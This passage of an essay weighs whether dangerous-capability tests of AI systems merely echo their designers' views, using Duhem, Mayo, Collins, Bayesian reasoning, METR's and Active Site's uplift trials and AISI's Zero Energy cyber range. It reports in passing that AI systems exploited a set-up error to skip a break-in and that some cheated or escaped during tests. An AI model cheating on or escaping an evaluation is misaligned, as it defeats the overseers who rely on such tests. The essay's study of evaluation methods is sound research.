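Premises 1 and 2 are not enough. A test that returned random numbers would often contradict its designers' expectations, but nobody would learn anything from it, so the argument needs premise 3 to rule out surprises caused by a broken test. It needs premise 4 because experts don't have to change their views in response to even a sound result if each of them can reinterpret it to fit what they already thought.

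Premise 2 is also too broad for the argument, because it counts results that contradicted anyone's expectations, while premise 1 is about the designers' views. If a virologist who had no part in a test misjudges its result, that doesn't show whether the test restates its designers' opinions.

### Choosing the question without choosing the score

Suppose an employer selects plumbers by testing their Latin. The employer may be surprised by some of the scores, but the test is still based on the employer's opinion that good plumbers know Latin.

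Designers of dangerous capability tests have the same kind of control. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a planning stage in which an organisation decides which impacts to emphasise, how to measure success and failure, and how much risk to accept, all of which it can do before it has any scores. AISI could be astonished that AI systems solved its Zero Energy network and still not doubt that breaking into a simulated network was worth measuring. A surprising score is therefore evidence that designers' opinions don't determine the score, but those opinions may still determine what designers test and how they interpret the score.

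But designers give up some control when they decide in advance what each score will mean. If the employer has promised to hire anyone who scores above 70%, it has to hire an applicant who unexpectedly scores 75%, even though it may not want to. The critic's point is strongest when designers see the score before deciding what it means. The choice of question is less troubling as long as the designers publish it, since anyone who thinks Latin is irrelevant to plumbing can ignore the results.

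The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo (2018), in *Tour II Falsification, Pseudoscience, Induction*, rejects the more general idea that human choices in a test's design make its results subjective. She argues that a test's ability to catch mistakes is a real property of the test, even though people design it. If someone says that an experiment involved too many judgement calls to be objective, she suggests improving the design or developing better theories. A critic could answer that designers who all share an opinion may not notice that the design needs improving.

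Another weakness of premise 1 is that people can be surprised by their own opinions. Someone who rates 300 houses for charm, location and price, then adds up the ratings, may not have guessed which house would score highest. A test that relies on expert grading, like RAND's exercise, could surprise its designers in the same way even if its scores reflected only opinion. This objection is much weaker against Active Site's laboratory trial or METR's study of software developers, because opinions could not keep a participant's cells alive or make a programming task take longer.

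The converse of premise 1 does not hold either. A designer may predict a result correctly because they know the subject, just as an astronomer can predict an eclipse without causing it.

### Whose expectations failed

| Case | Who held the expectation | How they recorded it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Survey respondents | Median forecast and 80% intervals | AI scored higher |
| AISI's cyber time horizon | AISI, the designer | Fitted trend, not offered as a forecast | AI improved faster |
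| Zero Energy | AISI, the designer | Prediction made public with the result | AI did better |
| Virology team comparison | Biology experts and superforecasters | Median date | AI matched the best team years sooner |
| RAND and OpenAI biology studies | Participants in public debate | No prediction of the result | No significant benefit from AI |
| METR's developer trial | A lead designer, the developers and outside experts | Predictions of time saved | AI slowed the work down |
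| Active Site's laboratory trial | The designers and outside forecasters | Assumed success rates and forecasts | No overall benefit from AI |

Designers' own predictions were wrong in three of the seven rows: Zero Energy, METR's trial and Active Site's trial. The evidence is strongest for METR and Active Site, because only their designers are known to have made numerical predictions.

A critic who suspects safety organisations of wanting alarming results will find METR's and Active Site's trials the hardest to explain. In both, the designers expected AI to help a great deal, then published a result that contradicted that expectation. Zero Energy contradicted AISI's prediction in the alarming direction, so it fits that suspicion more easily.

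Grey and Segerie (2025) write in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that capabilities often emerge faster than experts expect. The four rows in which AI systems worked alone fit that claim. In the two trials of people using AI with recorded predictions, people benefited less than predicted. Experts may tend to underestimate what AI systems can do and overestimate how much they will help people, but these cases are too few to establish a pattern.

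The table can't show how often designers are wrong, because its cases became well known partly for being surprising. When a trial comes out as its designers assumed, the assumption appears only in the paper's statistical section, and newspapers don't report it. The 2025 survey that covered Cybench is a useful exception because the organisers chose five benchmarks in advance and Epoch AI reported all five results. The median forecast was almost exact on two of them, so someone who heard only about Cybench would think the forecasters were much worse than they were.

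A fair way to count how often designers were surprised would be to take every uplift trial that published a sample-size calculation and compare the success rates its designers assumed with the rates they found. Nobody appears to have done this.

The missing count doesn't matter if the critic claims that every dangerous capability test merely reflects its designers' views, because one sound counterexample refutes that claim, however it was found. But it does matter if the critic claims only that most tests do, because a hand-picked list of exceptions then proves very little.

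### What selective reporting does to the odds

Bayes' rule can show how much very little is. It updates the odds between two hypotheses after new evidence:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence | independent) ÷ P(evidence | echo).

Here "independent" means that a test's results don't depend on the designers' views, and "echo" means that they mostly reflect those views. For simplicity, suppose that every test is one or the other.

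Suppose also that independent tests contradict their designers' expectations 40% of the time and echoing tests 10% of the time. (All the figures in this example are invented.) A contradiction is then four times as likely if the tests are independent. A reader who starts with odds of 1 to 1 and learns that one randomly chosen test contradicted its designers' expectations should move to 4 to 1, or 80% confidence that tests are independent. If three randomly chosen tests all did so, the odds would be 4³, or 64 to 1.

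Results that agree with the designers are evidence too. Independent tests produce them 60% of the time and echoing tests 90% of the time, so each agreement multiplies the odds by two-thirds. If the three contradictions came from a full record of ten tests, the odds would be

4³ × (2/3)⁷ ≈ 3.7 to 1,

or about 79% confidence. If they came from 30 tests, the odds would be 4³ × (2/3)²⁷, which is roughly 1 to 890, and the reader should be almost certain that the tests are echoes. The same three contradictions favour independence if there were ten agreements or fewer, and echoing if there were more.

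Now suppose that only surprises get reported, and the reader hears of three contradictions without knowing how many tests were run. Every reported case would be a contradiction under either hypothesis, so learning that these three were contradictions leaves the odds at 1 to 1. The number of reports doesn't help much either, because eight independent tests would produce about three contradictions on average, and so would 30 echoing ones.

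Large contradictions are stronger evidence that tests are independent. If independent tests produced a very large contradiction 20% of the time and echoing tests only 1% of the time, each such contradiction would multiply the odds of independence by 20, and it would take 14 tests without one to cancel its effect. In the earlier example, three or four agreements cancel an ordinary contradiction. The two best-documented contradictions were large. Active Site's AI group succeeded about an eighth as often as the designers had assumed. METR's lead author expected AI to halve the time tasks took, but they took longer with AI.

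### Blaming the test for a failed prediction

A contradiction might also come from a fault in the test, and it can be hard to tell whether it does. In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, the French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem argues that nobody can derive a prediction from a single hypothesis, because physicists also rely on theories about their instruments and much else. When a prediction fails, they learn that at least one of these assumptions is wrong, but not which one.

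One of his examples concerns polarised light. F. E. Neumann had assumed that it vibrates parallel to what physicists call its plane of polarisation. O. Wiener worked out that, if so, two overlapping beams should produce light and dark bands in a particular arrangement. The bands did not appear, and Wiener concluded that Neumann was wrong. But Henri Poincaré showed that physicists could keep Neumann's idea if they gave up a different assumption, about which kind of energy determines brightness.

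AISI's prediction that no system released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy had the same structure. It depended on beliefs about how capable the systems would be and on the network working as designed. The newest systems solved it, but a set-up error had let them skip the initial break-in. Either the systems were more capable than AISI had thought, or they succeeded because of the error, or both.

Two experts could divide the blame in opposite ways. Let H be the claim that the systems could not have succeeded from the intended starting point, and A the claim that the error made no difference. If both were true, the systems would have failed, so their success shows that at least one is false. Suppose that an expert was 90% sure of H and 60% sure of A beforehand, that the two beliefs are independent, and that success is equally likely in all the remaining cases. Then

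P(H | success) = (0.9 × 0.4) ÷ (1 − 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 78%,

and the expert's confidence in A falls to 13%. An expert who started with the two probabilities swapped would end with only 13% confidence in H. After the same result, one of them still thinks the systems have clear limits and the other thinks those limits have probably gone.

Mayo objects to this treatment of Duhem's problem because anyone can adjust the starting probabilities to put the blame where they want it. She thinks a scientific inquiry must be able to begin finding out what actually caused the failure. Her example is prions, the proteins that cause the brain disease kuru. Biologists had believed that every infectious agent contains nucleic acid. But boiling, ultraviolet light and other treatments that kill viruses and bacteria did not destroy prions, and at least one of them should have if prions contained nucleic acid. Substances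 that destroy proteins did destroy them.

AISI can investigate Zero Energy in a similar way. It built its network and can change one part at a time, so it is closer to Duhem's watchmaker, who can inspect each wheel, than to his physicist, whom he compared to a doctor diagnosing a patient without taking the body apart. If AISI reran the 2026 systems from outside the network and they still succeeded, the error could not explain their success.

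For the virology results, the best support for premise 3 is that two organisations found much the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) recounts the philosopher Ian Hacking's argument about dense bodies in cells, which look the same under microscopes that work on different physical principles. Hacking argued that it would be a preposterous coincidence if unrelated instruments all produced the same false pattern. AISI's test and the Virology Capabilities Test are less independent than two kinds of microscope, because both groups of designers worry about AI risk, but the tests share few design choices.

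Surprising results also tend to get more scrutiny. The encyclopedia describes how Einstein and his colleague de Haas stopped looking for errors in a measurement of the electron once their value agreed with their theory. Others repeated the measurement and eventually agreed on a value that didn't fit the theory. In the laboratory trial, researchers from SecureBio and RAND went back through participants' conversations and notebooks after the trial found no overall benefit. They would have had less reason to look for mistakes if it had found the large benefit most people expected. Unsurprising results may therefore contain more undiscovered faults than the results in the table.

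### The experimenters' regress

To find a fault in a test, people usually need some idea of what a working test would show, and they may disagree about that. In 1969, the American physicist Joseph Weber claimed to have detected gravitational waves with a large aluminium bar that was supposed to vibrate when a wave passed. Feiten writes in *Detecting Gravitational Radiation* that Weber reported about seven detections a day, more than theories of the universe seemed to allow. Six other detectors found nothing. Weber criticised all six experiments, and some of his critics found fault with five of them.

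The sociologist Harry Collins interviewed the physicists involved and saw in their dispute what he later called the experimenters' regress. To find out whether detectable waves reach the Earth, physicists need a good detector. They can judge a detector only by whether it gives the right result, but the right result depends on whether there are waves to detect. Collins (1975), in *The Seven Sexes*, argues that a scientist can therefore keep dismissing failed replications almost indefinitely by saying the other side did the experiment badly.

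Some of Weber's critics tried to escape the regress by calibrating their detectors with electrical pulses sent into the bars, and found them at least as sensitive as his. Collins (1985), in *Changing Order*, replies that this need not have settled the matter, because Weber could have denied that an electrical pulse imitates a gravitational wave. The dispute ended for most physicists around 1975. Collins (1981), in *Son of Seven Sexes*, attributes this to forthright negative statements, first from a physicist named Garwin, about results that were ambivalent.

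Active Site's trial, viewed as a test for uplift, found no overall benefit from AI. Someone sure that AI helps novices can call it a bad test because the tasks were too hard, the time too short and the participants too unskilled at using AI, while someone sure that AI doesn't help can say it worked perfectly. Both judge the trial by whether it gave the answer they consider correct.

Believers in uplift can also redefine it. When a comparison of two methods for processing the bars' signals went against Weber, he argued that gravitational waves must be a different kind of signal from the pulses in the comparison. Similarly, someone might now say that AI mainly helps highly motivated people who have a year to work, unlike the trial's participants. That may well be true, but the trial tested a different claim.

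Critics of Collins doubt that the regress is as hard to escape as he suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Weber's opponents exchanged data and analysis programs and confirmed one another's results. Allan Franklin argues in *Notes to Experiment in Physics* that the episode isn't at all typical of physics experiments. The physicists told Collins that they judged one another partly by reputation, personality and nationality, but Feiten observes that people can use unscientific criteria even when scientific ones are available. Collins says he never claimed that Weber's critics behaved irrationally or that replication is impossible.

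Designers of an uplift trial could calibrate it by adding a third group of novices who get help that everyone expects to work, such as a human tutor or detailed written instructions. If this group failed too, a null result for AI would mean little. If it did far better than the group with only the internet, the trial could evidently detect useful help, though someone could still object that a tutor helps in different ways from an AI system.

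### What counts as a severe test

Mayo (2024) answers both problems by holding that we have evidence for a claim only to the extent that it has passed a test that would probably have found flaws in it if there were any. She calls the probability that a test would find such flaws the test's severity.

METR's developer trial shows that a test's severity depends on the exact claim being tested. If AI had saved developers 24% of their time, as they predicted, METR would have had less than a 1 in 10 million chance of measuring a slowdown as large as the 19% it found. The claim that AI did not save them that much has therefore passed an extremely severe test. The test was still fairly severe for the claim that AI slowed them down at all, because if AI had made no difference, METR would have had about a 1.5% chance of measuring a slowdown that large.

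The claim that AI slowed the developers down by more than 15% has passed only a weak test. If the true slowdown had been exactly 15%, METR would still have measured 19% or more about a third of the time. Anyone who cites 19% as a precise figure is claiming more than the trial tested.

Anthropic's experiment on planning how to acquire a bioweapon is at the other extreme. No possible score could have reached the company's level of concern, so the experiment had no severity as a test of the claim that the AI system was below that level.

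These probabilities cover only random error. They are valid only if METR recorded times properly and developers didn't work differently because they knew when they were allowed to use AI. Collins could say the regress returns here, since anyone who dislikes the result can question these assumptions. METR partly answered this by examining 20 possible explanations for the slowdown, but it could not estimate the probability that it had missed one.

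By the same standard, a hand-picked list of surprises is what Mayo calls "bad evidence, no test", because anyone looking for surprises would find some whether or not most tests are independent of their designers.

### The price of explaining a result away

Duhem did not think that scientists could or should defend a failing theory forever. *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses* (Joy, 1979) argues that commentators have misread him, and that his view does not imply that someone can always save a hypothesis by adjusting other assumptions. Duhem appeals to good sense to decide when to abandon a theory. The French physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot, for example, spent years adding corrections to the theory that light consists of tiny projectiles, but gave it up after an experiment showed that light travels faster in air than in water, although logic alone did not compel him to. Duhem adds that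 vanity and self-interest delay such decisions, which is a reason to be wary when a company interprets tests of its own product.

Explaining a result away usually implies something else that people can check. Biologists who discounted the Virology Capabilities Test because it only measures written answers were implying that a high-scoring system might not make novices competent in a laboratory. Active Site's trial later gave them some support. SecureBio and RAND researchers attribute part of that trial's null result to bad advice from the 2025 systems, so they expect better systems to help more. If a large trial with newer systems also found no benefit, their explanation would look much weaker.

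An explanation also needs support beyond the result it was invented to explain. Philosophers have proposed that data can support a hypothesis only if nobody used those data to construct it. Mayo considers this the most promising version of the idea that evidence should be new, but thinks it is too vague and neither necessary nor sufficient for a good test. The SecureBio and RAND explanation has some such support, because the notebooks recorded which pieces of DNA participants had used, but a new trial would test it better.

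Companies and experts can sometimes avoid the implications of a test result without penalty. A company that says only that it "cannot rule out" a danger has made no prediction that could fail, and an expert who said that a high score would be alarming can quietly keep the same estimate of the risk after seeing one.

Premise 4 is therefore true of scores and of narrow claims about them, such as how AI compares with a top team on the virology questions. It is much less secure for conclusions about risk. Experts' estimates of epidemic risk did not rise after the virology result, and there was no recorded rule for judging whether this was justified.

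### Each side's best case

A defender of the tests should claim less than the original argument does. On at least two occasions, designers recorded a numerical prediction, ran a trial whose outcome their opinions could not decide, and published a result far from what they had predicted. Chance is a poor explanation for either miss, and nobody has found a flaw large enough to explain one. METR's designers and Active Site's believed that AI would help a great deal, so they can't have built that belief into the measurements. If opinion did not determine these results, critics can't assume that it determines others and have to show how it entered a particular test. Experts can still argue about what the results mean, but the tests have discredited some beliefs that used to be respectable.

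The critic can accept all of this and reply that the results constrain what experts believe about the tests, but hardly constrain what they believe about anything that matters for policy. Officials want to know whether an AI system is dangerous, and a score can't settle that without further judgement. Designers still decide which dangers to test for, and companies still decide, usually after seeing the results, whether 44% on a virology test is alarming. Experts who were badly wrong about a score could leave their estimates of the risk unchanged, and nobody could show that this was unreasonable. The critic can add that two or three well-documented surprises, out of an unknown number of tests, prove nothing about the usual case.

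The defender argues more convincingly that designers' opinions don't determine the scores, at least in the trials with recorded predictions. The critic has the better case on what the scores mean, and that dispute continues mainly because experts and companies seldom say in advance what they would conclude from each possible result.

### Recording what each result would mean

Designers already record expected results when they calculate how many participants they need. They could also record a range for each expectation, which would show how surprised they should be by a result, and what they would conclude from each outcome.

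For example, suppose a company preparing to repeat Active Site's trial set a hypothetical danger threshold of 5 percentage points of uplift. It could commit to keeping its strictest safeguards if the whole confidence interval lies above 5 points, and to relaxing some of them if the whole interval lies below. If the interval includes 5, the company would call the trial inconclusive and pay for a larger one. Active Site's interval ran from 9.9 points worse with AI to 6.9 points better, so under this rule the 2025 trial would have been inconclusive, and neither worried nor relaxed experts could have claimed that it supported their view.

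Experts could record their interpretations as probabilities. If D is the claim that a system is dangerous and R is an alarming test result, then

P(D) = P(R) × P(D | R) + P(not R) × P(D | not R).

An expert's present estimate must equal the average of the estimates they would hold after each possible result, weighted by how likely they think each result is. Suppose an expert puts the danger at 10%, gives the alarming result a 30% chance and says it would raise their estimate to 20%. Then the reassuring result must lower it to about 5.7%. If the expert would not lower the estimate at all, their answers are inconsistent, and they can find this out before the test. Researchers should ask the same experts again after the test.

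Designers could also list the assumptions the test depends on and check each one in advance. For a cyber range, a human expert might confirm that nobody can reach the protected parts without first breaking in. This would limit Duhem's problem, because an expert who wanted to blame the test would have to point to a listed assumption that had failed its check, or to an unlisted one and explain why nobody had listed it.

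The best remedy for selective reporting is a public register in which designers enter every planned test and its predicted result before running it. An outside body would publish all the outcomes, including the unsurprising ones, so that anyone could calculate how often designers are right. People who disagree about the danger should enter predictions too. If a sceptic and a worried expert agree beforehand on what a result would mean, neither can easily accuse the designers of choosing its meaning after seeing the result.

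No record can cover every possibility, as AISI and OpenAI learned when AI systems cheated or escaped during tests. Designers need to be able to change their rules, but they should date each change, give a reason for it, and make it before they know which outcome it would favour. Active Site's designers came close to this when they lowered the amount of virus that counted as a success, because they did not yet know which participants had used AI.
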